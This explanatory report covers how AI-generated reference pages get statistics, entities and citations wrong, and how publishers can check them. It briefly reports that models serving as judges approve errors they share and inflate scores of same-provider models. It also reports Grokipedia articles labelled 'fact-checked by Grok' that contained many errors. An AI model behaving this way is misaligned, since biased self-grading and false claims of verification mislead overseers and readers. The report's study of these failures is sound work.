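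A request for a statistic can also be ambiguous. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) lists 11 statistics that might answer a question about growth and inflation, including gross domestic product (GDP), gross domestic income and two versions of the consumer price index. A model has to choose among them, and its answer may not mention the choice.

### How a plausible figure goes wrong

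A wrong statistic is often a real number that belongs somewhere else.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Another institution or campus | A page about one campus gives the total for the whole state system |
| Another period | A page gives enrolment for autumn 2024 as the figure for autumn 2025 |
| Another definition | A page gives a country's net debt as its gross debt |
| Another unit | A page says unemployment "rose by 1%" when it went from 4% to 5% |
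| A forecast given as an outcome | A page says an economy "grew" by the amount that someone had predicted |
| A superseded data release | A page gives a figure that the statistics office has since revised |

Confusing percent with percentage points is an easy error to miss because both numbers in the sentence are right. A change from 4% to 5% is a rise of one percentage point, or 25%. A rise of 1% would take the rate only to 4.04%.

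Sometimes an AI tool gives a number that doesn't match any figure in the source. In one of Tebrake's examples, a tool gave a debt figure of 117.1. The source, the October 2024 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. Because 117.1 lies between the two, a reader who knew only the rough size of the debt would have no reason to doubt it.

Revisions to official statistics can be large. *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese, 2025) describes how Nigeria updated the basis of its national accounts after 20 years and found that its economy was almost 60% bigger than previously estimated. A page with the old figure would have matched an official source but been badly out of date.

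An official figure can also be wrong at the time of publication. By 2007, private analysts put Argentina's inflation at up to three times the official rate, according to Kroese, the IMF's chief statistician. A publisher can't settle such a dispute, but it can name its source and say that independent estimates differ.

### Several correct enrolment figures

Even a correct official number can be hard to describe. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistics office. A query for the average number of students at small Roman Catholic primary schools during 2003 and 2004 returns 13,755.

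The figure 13,755 is the total number of pupils at all small Catholic schools, averaged over two school years. It can't be the size of an average school, because "small" in this table means fewer than 101 pupils. A model given only the question and the number could easily write that the average small Catholic school had 13,755 pupils, and checking that the number appears in the source would not catch the mistake.

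University figures vary more, because students can study part-time or online, or enrol for only part of a year. A hypothetical university might have 10,000 full-time and 6,000 part-time students on campus in the autumn, plus 3,000 part-time students online. Over the whole year, 23,500 different people enrol.

| What the figure counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People on campus in the autumn | 10,000 + 6,000 | 16,000 |
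| All people enrolled in the autumn | 10,000 + 6,000 + 3,000 | 19,000 |
| Full-time equivalents, with two part-time students as one | 10,000 + 9,000 ÷ 2 | 14,500 |
| Full-time equivalents, with three part-time students as one | 10,000 + 9,000 ÷ 3 | 13,000 |
| Everyone enrolled at any time in the year | Count of different people | 23,500 |

All five figures are correct, but the largest is 81% higher than the smallest. The full-time equivalent also depends on how the university converts part-time students, so the term alone doesn't fully define the figure. A ranking site that used the yearly count for one university and the full-time equivalent for another would make two identical universities look very different in size.

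A database may split one institution across several records. In the United States, colleges report their enrolment to a federal data system called IPEDS, which has listed Arizona State University under two records, "Campus Immersion" for students on campus and "Digital Immersion" for those online. Software that takes the first record matching the university's name would leave out tens of thousands of students. A profile of the whole university needs both records, though the Campus Immersion record is enough for a page about campus housing.

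### The IMF's test of growth figures

*StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could copy simple figures from a named source. The researchers entered the same prompt 25 times, asking for a spreadsheet file with a table of annual economic growth in the G7 from 2018 to 2025, using data from the latest *World Economic Outlook*. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the results for ChatGPT.

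| How the researchers entered the prompt | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Once in each of ten conversations | 10 | 17% |
| Repeatedly in one conversation, with the report uploaded | 5 | 14% |

These are almost certainly percentages of individual figures, because the percentage of the ten tables that were entirely correct could not be 34% or 17%. A full table has 56 figures, covering seven countries over eight years, so at 17% an average table would have nine or ten correct figures.

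The middle row is probably the best guide for a publisher, because a publisher that generates thousands of pages usually starts a new conversation for each one. Within a single conversation, the model can see its earlier tables and may repeat them, so ten runs could provide little more information than one.

The result with the uploaded report is surprising, since a source document should help. Five runs are too few to show that uploading the report made things worse, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. The drug-label tests by Xiong and colleagues suggest a reason, because their models did much better with the relevant passages than with the full label. The *World Economic Outlook* is a long report with many tables, and the model had to find the right rows and columns.

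In December 2025, Kroese described the same kind of failure, in which most of the numbers were close but wrong. He considers such near misses more dangerous than wild errors because they are harder to detect. Some may have come from earlier editions of the report, which had different estimates for the same years. The request also mixed outcomes with forecasts. If the team ran the test before the end of 2025, as Kroese's article suggests, the growth figure for that year could only have been a projection. Even a page that copied the table correctly would then need to mark the last column as a forecast.

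The models are probably from 2025 or earlier, and a late-2026 model with web search would very likely score higher, but a higher score alone would not make the method suitable for a reference page. If errors were independent, a model that got 99% of figures right would still make at least one error in about two out of five 56-figure tables.

### Repeated questions about British GDP

*Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), from Britain's Market Research Society, describes a smaller test with more tools. Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness, members of the society's Census and GeoDems Group, asked for the percentage change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973. They chose old data because few websites carry it. They ran the test on 4 and 5 June 2025 and used Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures as the correct answers.

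| Source | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Google Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Microsoft Copilot, first run | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Microsoft Copilot, second run | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Google's summary above its search results | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 3.7% or 13.2% |
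| Llama without web access, first run | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama without web access, second run | −1.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% | −0.9% |

Perplexity gave a different answer on every run, and ChatGPT declined to answer the second time. Claude gave no figures but found the right sources. Llama, writing from memory, produced four different sets of numbers in four runs, which is what one would expect if it had never learned the figures and was generating plausible ones each time.

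One of the wrong answers, from ChatGPT, may have been copied correctly from an earlier ONS release. It differs from the current figures only in the first two quarters of 1973, by 0.1 points in each. The ONS revised its figures for those quarters at some point between 2018 and 2025, and the old numbers were still on another of its pages.

Google's summary seems to have given growth since the same quarter a year earlier in at least one of its two figures for the fourth quarter, when the question asked for growth since the previous quarter. That figure was 3.7%. Compounding the four ONS figures gives the same growth from the end of 1972 to the end of 1973 (1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 ≈ 1.037). The correct ONS page was the top link under the summary.

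Running a request twice is an easy way to find figures that a model is guessing. But agreement between runs is weak evidence that a figure is right, because if a search finds the same outdated page each time, the model will probably repeat the number on it. This test covered only one question about one year, so its results can't be used to rank the tools, most of which have changed a great deal since.

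### How StatGPT works

The IMF developed StatGPT with the software company EPAM Systems to avoid having a language model produce the numbers. The model turns the user's question into a structured query, which is a request with a fixed place for each detail. For the G7 question, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The user asks for G7 growth from 2018 to 2025 in ordinary language.
2. The model selects a dataset, the seven countries, an indicator such as the annual percentage change in real GDP, and the years. It writes these as codes in SDMX, an international standard for exchanging statistics.
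3. The user checks the query. They might notice, for example, that it names GDP at current prices, which includes inflation.
4. Software sends the query to the statistical agency's database, which returns the stored values.
5. A language model uses the returned data to answer the original question.

In a presentation, Tebrake rules out hallucinations because the query is one "that you control". Tebrake and colleagues also write that users get the exact published figures "every time". That is a fair description of the database lookup in the fourth step, since the same query will return the same values until the agency changes them. But the model can still choose the wrong codes in the second step, and the user may approve them without understanding how they differ from the right ones.

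The last step, which appears in the Market Research Society's account, can also introduce errors. A model could mislabel a forecast as an outcome or attach a value to the wrong year. A publisher can avoid some of these errors by having software copy the values, with their units and dates, directly from the database into the page.

The approach is also limited by the data StatGPT covers. When the society wrote its report in July 2025, it had seen only demonstrations, and StatGPT had no connection to Nomis or the UK Data Service, two large collections of British data. The society thought the design was sound and wanted someone to connect StatGPT to these collections and test it. The developers hoped that companies such as OpenAI and Google would eventually pass statistical questions to StatGPT, which would help people who never visit a statistics office's website.

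### Choosing the wrong table, code or unit

A query can only be as precise as the database's descriptions of its data. Data Stewards warns that when these descriptions lack detail, a system may return the wrong series, unit or period. For example, it may treat "inflation" as whichever price index is easiest to find.

Two tests from autumn 2026 measure how often newer models make such mistakes. Both used systems other than StatGPT for a similar task. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to fetch figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The 30 tasks included finding the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. Each request named the right dataset, so the model only had to select the right data within it. Necula ran every task three times under four conditions. An answer counted as exact only if the dataset,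 selection, format, values and unit were all correct.

| What the model had | Exact answers | Wrong answers among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| A description of the dataset | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| The description and up to three attempts, with error messages | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| The description and up to three attempts, without error messages | 76.7% | 20.7% |

Giving the model a description of the dataset that listed its codes and explained its units cut the number of answers with the wrong selection from 39 out of 90 to four. This is probably the most useful result for a publisher, because statistical offices already publish such descriptions and giving one to the model takes very little effort.

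The gain from extra attempts is less impressive than it looks, because they mostly helped where the program had not run at all. Of the 44 failures with the description and a single attempt, 15 were programs that a safety checker had rejected for using a forbidden software module. Telling the model what had gone wrong did not change the number of exact answers, perhaps because the messages were about the code and never about a wrong statistic.

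The last column matters more for publishing. Even in the best condition, about one in five programs that ran without any warning gave a wrong answer. Most of these errors involved the format or unit, and some answers with a wrong format may have contained the right numbers, so the figure makes the problem look worse than it is. But labelling a percentage as percentage points would be a real error on a country page.

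Necula also found that vague instructions can make a model look less accurate than it is. The first version of the test didn't tell the model how to label units and ranked lists, and only 53.3% of its answers were exact when it had three attempts and received error messages. Adding labeling rules, with nothing else changed, raised the share of exact answers to 76.7%. A publisher who wants "percentage points" written in a particular way should likewise say so in the request.

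Lageweg and colleagues set a harder task, in which the system also had to find the right table among more than a thousand. Their questions cover 1,030 English and 1,211 Dutch tables from Statistics Netherlands. A search tool picked five tables for each question. For 65% of the English questions and 56% of the Dutch ones, those five included every table needed.

Many tables are nearly identical. Some regional statistics have a separate table for each year, because Dutch municipalities merge and their boundaries change. Tables on the same subject can also define terms differently. "Green energy" includes biomass in one table but not in another, so a model could take a correct figure from each and report a fall in green energy that never happened.

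Whether the model had the right tables greatly affected its accuracy. The researchers scored how well the numbers in each answer matched the correct ones, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. On the English questions, GPT-6 scored 0.74 when it received the right tables and 0.52 when it had to rely on the search.

Scores were far lower under the strictest marking, with no model getting more than 16% of its answers fully correct, even with the right tables. These low scores reflect the marking more than the models' ability. Depending on the model and language, between 17% and 53% of answers selected the right data and returned the right numbers but failed because their columns differed from the expected ones.

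A publisher of university profiles can reuse queries, whereas both tests required a new one each time. A site with 3,000 profiles might use only ten statistics. A model can draft the ten queries, and an editor can check the results of each against the official website for a few universities, including one with several campuses and one with a missing value. Software can then run the same queries for every university, changing only the identifier.

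A correct query can also return nothing. Kroese reports that fewer than 15% of people responded to the UK's Labour Force Survey at one point in 2023, and that the authorities temporarily suspended the employment figures that rely on it. When a figure is missing, the page should show the last published one with its date, or no figure, rather than a model's estimate.

### The two Bill Adairs

Selecting the right statistic doesn't help if the software looks up the wrong institution. Grokipedia confused Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, with a baseball player of the same name, which shows how convincing a page based on this kind of mistake can be.

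According to the merged biography, its subject hit 20 home runs in a season with the Montgomery Rebels, and managing the Chicago White Sox in 1970 showed his "readiness for higher-level responsibilities". The article then described him going to Arizona State University, becoming a journalist, founding PolitiFact and winning a Pulitzer Prize.

xAI hasn't explained how this happened, but the likely cause is a search by name. Such a search would find pages about both men, and a model that treats them as one person will write a career change to connect them. The invented connection makes the combined biography easier to believe.

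Comparing dates would have worked better than checking each sentence against a source, because the baseball player died in 2002, several years before PolitiFact existed. Checking each sentence would not have been enough, because one reliable source supports the claim about the home runs and another supports the claim about PolitiFact.

Grokipedia mixed up facts about the two men even though it had a separate article titled "Bill Adair (journalist)". LLMpedia similarly merged two places called "Dresden".

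Adair counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, or about one for every 175 words. Seven were inventions, including the claim that PolitiFact started by checking statements in the Tampa mayor's race. He found no errors in Wikipedia's article about him, which is about an eighth as long. Few people could check these articles better than Adair, so his count is probably reliable, but it covers only one Grokipedia entry. Both Grokipedia articles were labeled as fact-checked by Grok.

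The small share of inventions supports the writer Mike Caulfield's argument, in an essay about Grokipedia, that people should stop assuming AI errors are hallucinations because the habit makes them worse at analysing what went wrong. The cause of an error also affects how an editor should correct it. An editor can delete an invented award, but if a home run belongs to someone else, the editor has to find every other fact from the same source, since those probably belong to the other person too.

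### Identifiers for institutions

Universities are easier to identify than people because public registries give most of them unique codes. IPEDS assigns each US college a number called a unit ID. The Research Organization Registry (ROR) covers research organisations worldwide, including universities and many hospitals. Each record contains a unique code, the organisation's location and website, its other names, and often links to related organisations.

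A publisher should match each profile to its codes once, using the name, city and website, and have a person decide any doubtful cases. The software should then look up every figure by code. Miami University and the University of Miami have different unit IDs, so a search by ID for one can't return the other's enrolment. The code also stays useful when a university changes its name.

The code should be stored with everything else that gives the figure its meaning. For the invented university above, the record for one enrolment figure might look like this:

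| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Institution | Unit ID and ROR code |
| Definition | All students, on campus and online |
| Unit | People, each counted once |
| Period | Autumn 2025 |
| Status | Reported, not forecast |
| Data release | Name and date of the edition |
| Value | 19,000 |

Software can use this record to fill in a sentence such as "In autumn 2025, 19,000 people were studying at the university, on campus or online." If the publisher also keeps the codes of source documents, it can protect text in the same way by giving the model only documents that carry the university's code. The model would then be less likely to add another university's history by accident.

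Using identifiers still takes judgement. If someone matches a profile to the wrong code, every figure on the page will be wrong in a consistent way, which makes the error harder to notice. Two registries may also divide institutions differently. An ROR record for a university usually covers the whole organisation, while IPEDS may split it, as with Arizona State. Similarly, several US hospital sites can share one Medicare certification number, so a bed count might cover buildings in different towns.

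### College chatbots and the people who rely on them

Some colleges give out incorrect information about themselves through their chatbots. The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* describes tests of community college chatbots by the Markup and its parent organisation, CalMatters. The chatbots usually answered common questions correctly but did worse on specific ones.

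East Los Angeles College's chatbot identified Alberto Román as the college's president, although he had left the previous year to become chancellor of the district. It also gave the wrong opening hours for the financial aid office. When the reporters asked in Spanish whether they needed a Social Security number to enrol, it gave instructions for updating the number on file. Fresno City College's chatbot sometimes sent students to the wrong office. A student there got correct information about free food only when she made a typing error in her question, and the reporters got the same result.

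Language models inventing facts does not explain most of these errors. The Los Angeles district's chatbot relied on a library of questions and answers that staff maintained by hand and reviewed at least once or twice a year, so the former president's name probably came from an outdated entry. Santa Monica College's chatbot, which uses ChatGPT and takes its information from the college's website, answered most questions correctly, though it mentioned the campus counselling centre only later. The reporters give no score for either system, so the comparison is informal, but it suggests that an up-to-date source matters more than whether a person or a model writes the answer.

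The Markup and the IMF both tested answers to questions, not published profiles of universities or hospitals, so their results can't provide an error rate for such profiles. A direct test would compare every figure in a random sample of profiles with the official record for the same institution, definition and period.

Mistakes about colleges can affect where students apply. *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?* (Prothero, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 5,000 US high school students by the education consultancy EAB. The share who used AI to research colleges rose from 26% in spring 2025 to 46% by the end of the year. About one in five students had removed a college from their list because of information from a chatbot, and nearly half had discovered a new one.

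The survey didn't measure whether the information was accurate, so we can't tell how many of those rejections were mistakes. Some of the colleges may have been poor choices that a good counsellor would also have ruled out. EAB also asked students how they felt about AI, and the most common answer was "skeptical", at 37%.

*AI Gains Ground as a College-Search Tool for Parents* (Walsh, 2026) describes EAB's survey of more than 2,500 parents in April and May 2026. About a third used AI tools in the college search, and 11% named them among the most helpful sources, compared with 53% for campus events. Colleges' own websites were the most widely used source, at 73%. Chatbots such as Santa Monica's also draw on those websites, so a wrong tuition fee there could mislead both parents who read the page and students who ask the chatbot.

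## Checking drafts claim by claim before publication

A model can misreport even a well-chosen source, so a publisher has to check each draft before release. Checking each claim against its source works better than reading the page from top to bottom, because a false sentence in generated text usually reads as smoothly as the true ones around it.

### The procedure in order

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "Adults taking ordinary metformin tablets start at 500 mg twice a day with meals and can take up to 2,550 mg a day." An editor would check it in five steps.

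1. Split the text into claims. This sentence has two, a starting dose and a maximum, and both must keep the words "adults taking ordinary metformin tablets". The editor should not add a condition that the draft lacks, because that would hide an omission.
2. Rank the claims by the harm they could do if wrong. Doses, contraindications and interactions come before tuition fees and application deadlines, and those come before background such as the year a company was founded.
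3. Find the passage behind the citation. Here it is in section 2 of the US label, so a link to the whole label is too vague.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it unverifiable, the three verdicts in the LLMpedia tests. If the passage supports only part of a claim, the rest becomes a separate claim.
5. Repair or remove the claim. The editor corrects a contradicted value from the source and deletes an unverifiable claim unless another source supports it. A rewritten sentence goes back to step 3.

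Software can shorten the third step, at some risk. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) describes a system that compares a claim with the abstract of the cited paper and reads further only if the abstract is inconclusive. But abstracts often omit experimental conditions and limitations, so a checker should read the full passage for any medical claim, even when the abstract seems sufficient.

Automated fact-checking systems work in a similar order, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), but they also look for an earlier check of the same claim. A publisher with thousands of pages can do the same. Once a pharmacist has approved a statement of metformin's maximum dose, every page that repeats it can rely on that approval until the label changes.

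### What each checker can do

| Checker | Can check | May miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Whether a link works, a quotation matches its source, a number matches the record and locked wording is intact | False words around a correct number |
| Second model | Whether a passage supports a claim, for thousands of claims | Errors that it shares with the model that wrote the draft |
| Editor | Whether a source is suitable, and whether the page confuses two people or colleges | Medical errors that sound reasonable |
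| Pharmacist | Whether a dose suits the stated patients, and whether the evidence is current | Errors on pages that they have too little time to read closely |

The pharmacist's check requires professional judgement. *Distilling AI Workforce-Readiness Competencies for U.S. Pharmacists from Job Advertisements* concludes that pharmacists who check AI output must decide whether the evidence supports it, is current and applies to the patient.

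Software and a second model are cheap enough to run on every claim. People can then concentrate on the claims these checks flag and on all dangerous claims, including those that passed. Checking claims will not find a contraindication that the draft left out, so a drug page also needs the checklist of required label content.

### Sources that do not exist

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) describes three ways a citation can fail. The source may not exist, it may not support the specific claim, or it may be inadequate for the reader's purpose. Grokipedia has examples of all three.

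| Fault | Example from Grokipedia | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | An article that Charlie Savage never wrote | Search for it by title and author |
| The source exists but does not support the claim | A 2017 music ranking, cited for the death of the singer Feist's father in 2021 | Read the source |
| The source supports the claim but is poor | Instagram videos with unattributed commentary, cited in the entry on Adele's song "Hello" | Judge who produced it and how they knew |

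Tuquero, who found the second and third examples, notes that the music ranking never mentions the death and that Feist's father was still alive when it appeared. The videos may well contain what the entry took from them, but Wikipedia's standards generally rule out such sources.

Software often can't determine whether a cited source is invented. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, searched two scholarly databases for 17,443 citations that four older models had generated from memory. The search confirmed fewer than half of each model's citations and left 36% to 61% unresolved. A manual check of 100 citations indicated that many of the unresolved ones were invented. A failed search is therefore a good reason for an editor to check the citation, though some real documents, such as a college's annual report, may not be in any scholarly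 database.

The best-known recent test of references is an audit of five chatbots, published in BMJ Open in April 2026. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions in each of five fields: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The questions were adversarial, worded to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice.

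The researchers also asked for lists of ten scientific references. The median list scored 40% for completeness, and the middle half scored between 20% and 67%. None of the 25 lists was fully accurate, and errors ranged from wrong authors and broken links to invented papers, according to ScienceAlert. A real paper with a wrong author would also lose marks, so the score is not the percentage of references that were real.

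Two experts in each field judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% judged highly problematic. CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, points out that the adversarial questions may have raised these figures. Open-ended questions produced highly problematic answers 32% of the time, compared with 7% for closed questions. A request for a reference page is closer to an open-ended question, though a publisher wouldn't usually word it to provoke a wrong answer.

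The publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, is probably wrong to list 29 of Grok's 50 answers as highly problematic. All five chatbots together had only 49 such answers, and the paper's abstract reports a modest excess for Grok, so 29 is more likely Grok's total of "somewhat" and "highly" problematic answers combined.

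Somewhat newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reported that the share of invented references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which at least lets an editor see which answers lack sources.

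### Wiki Education's review

Unsupported claims with real citations may be much more common than invented sources. The best evidence comes from Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). Wiki Education trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them university students. In 2025 it used Pangram, a tool that detects generated text, to screen the 3,078 new articles its programmes had produced since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them (5.8%), all written after the launch of ChatGPT. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources.

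Only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12, had invented sources, though the staff had expected to find many. More than two-thirds, or at least 119, failed verification, meaning that a plausible sentence cited a real and relevant-looking source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. Wiki Education gives no count for the third fault, poor sources.

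These percentages describe only articles that a detector flagged, so they are not error rates for generated text in general. Wiki Education reports no comparable check of articles that people wrote unaided, some of which would surely fail too. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier. Still, a publisher that checked only whether sources exist would have passed 93% of the flagged articles.

Wiki Education's follow-up, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), describes what the organisation does now. If Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the contributor to quote the source paragraph that supports each claim. The text can return only if the contributor can do this. Staff treat the detector's result as a reason to check the text, not as proof that a model wrote it, and they cannot reliably measure how much generated text it misses.

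### Quotations that support only part of a claim

A publisher can ask a model to supply the supporting quotations itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), using 14 models and 222 questions based on US guidelines for heart disease and diabetes. Each model received the relevant guideline sections and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked that each quotation appeared in the cited section, and a judge model then decided whether the quotations supported every part of the claim.

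| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supported | Claims fully supported after a further search of the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

When a quotation failed to support a claim, the claim usually contained a detail that the quotation lacked. Direct contradictions were very rare. For example, one model wrote that doctors prefer atorvastatin at 40–80 mg or rosuvastatin at 20–40 mg for patients at high risk of heart disease. The quotation named both drugs but gave no doses. An editor who saw a genuine quotation about the right drugs could easily miss that the doses were unsupported and approve them.

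The last column shows that the missing evidence was often elsewhere in the sections the model had read. Claude Opus 5 therefore scored low more because it quoted poorly than because it made things up. Its sentences also tended to be long, though it did worse than GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length. Most models did better when explicitly told to support every point with quotations.

The judge's verdicts closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims, although both annotators had co-written the paper. As Zhang and colleagues stress, support is different from correctness, because a quotation from an outdated guideline can fully support a claim that is no longer true.

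### How small error rates add up

Even a very low error rate per claim can leave many faulty pages. Suppose each page has 20 critical facts, each fact has a 99.5% chance of being correct, and errors occur independently. The chance that all 20 facts on a page are correct is then 0.995^20, or about 90.5%, so a collection of a million pages would have about 95,000 faulty ones.

| Reliability of each fact | Pages without an error | Faulty pages in a million |
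|---|---|---|
| 99% | 81.8% | 182,000 |
| 99.5% | 90.5% | 95,000 |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 20,000 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 2,000 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a collection has reached the bottom row, where fewer than 1 fact in 10,000 is wrong, requires checking about 30,000 random claims and finding no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p for small p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

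A sample of 300 claims without an error therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. If the editor finds one error in the larger sample of 30,000, the required number rises to about 47,000. At two minutes a claim, checking 30,000 takes 1,000 hours. That may be reasonable for a collection of a million pages, but a small publisher could probably check all of its dangerous claims in less time.

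### Errors that share a cause

The figure of 95,000 depends on errors being independent, and in generated pages they often aren't. If software matches a college to the wrong record, every statistic on the college's page may be wrong. If a model misreads one drug label, the same wrong dose can appear on every page about that drug.

Suppose a million pages contain 20 facts each, and 0.5% of those facts, or 100,000, are still wrong. The errors could be on as few as 5,000 pages, if every fact on each faulty page is wrong, or as many as 100,000, if no page has more than one error. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, so the publisher can't use it to work out how many pages need repair.

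Clustering also affects sampling. The rule of three still works if an editor draws 30,000 claims individually at random from the whole collection. Checking all 20 claims on each of 1,500 random pages is more convenient but provides less information, because claims on the same page may be right or wrong together. A common approximation divides the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per page and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.2, the 30,000 claims provide about as much information as 6,250 independent ones. Finding no errors would then show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 2,100.

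Random sampling can also miss a rare error repeated on many pages. If 50 pages give the wrong dosing interval for methotrexate in a collection of 20 million claims, a sample of 30,000 claims has only about a 7% chance of including any of them. The publisher should therefore check every distinct dose instruction. Many pages repeat the same instructions, which reduces the work. A sample without errors also provides no evidence about pages that the publisher later generates with a different model or prompt.

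### Second models that make the same mistakes

Asking several models to check a claim helps less than asking the same number of independent checkers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so by the same formula as for sampled pages, the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

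Stronger judges made fewer errors but were more likely to make the same ones. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.56, the three together provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On the same test, a panel of six strong models and five weaker ones provided more independent information, but its majority vote was less accurate than the three models' vote (91.5% against 93.3%). On a second test, where the strong models did much worse, the mixed panel's vote was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%). The results of Hossain and colleagues suggest that adding weaker judges helps on some tasks and not on others. The shared errors are also a good reason for a publisher not to treat a unanimous verdict as proof.

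*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used a task closer to claim checking, in which "contradiction" was one of the possible labels. Its nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one. In about half of these unanimous mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there. A false contradiction wastes an editor's time but is less dangerous than approving a wrong dose.

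A model is especially likely to accept an error it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models used as judges mark wrong answers as correct when they agree with them, and especially inflate the scores of models from the same provider. Using a checking model from a different provider doesn't fully solve the problem, because Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between strong models from different providers as between three Gemini models. It is safer to give the checking model the source passage so that it doesn't have to rely on memory.

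Models also catch more errors when they are told to look for them. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models reviewed scientific papers containing 145 errors that researchers had inserted. The models caught only a small fraction, but a one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Gemini and GPT models working in sequence as auditors found invalid scoring formulas and wrong definitions of cancer stages that human reviewers had missed in published guidelines. When asked to update a guideline without being told to audit it, the models tended to repeat existing errors, including an invalid clinical trial number.

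### Human reviewers who trust fluent text

Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will notice an error. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 generated replies to patients' messages. Four of the replies contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the doctors dealt with the errors inadequately. 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply with an error.

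The patients were fictitious, so the doctors may have been less careful than usual. But professionals also report incomplete checking in real work. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports that 56 regular users at a Romanian hospital estimated that they checked 70% of generated clinical documents line by line. About 64% had found at least one error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less.

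Experience and training only partly protect reviewers from accepting errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged the readers to trust the rest. A reviewer who has just approved a hundred good pages is in a similar position. In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training still reasoned significantly worse when ChatGPT's advice contained deliberate errors.

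People can also miss errors in text that no model wrote. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted. Professional fact-checkers make mistakes too. PolitiFact listed a correct statement about the Nobel Prize ceremony among Grokipedia's errors and later had to publish a correction.

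Better models may make errors harder for reviewers to catch. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* argues that progress may remove obvious errors but leave subtle ones that readers are less likely to recognise. The argument rests on one small experiment, but it fits Wiki Education's experience. Most of the edits its staff removed had seemed acceptable until someone checked the sources.

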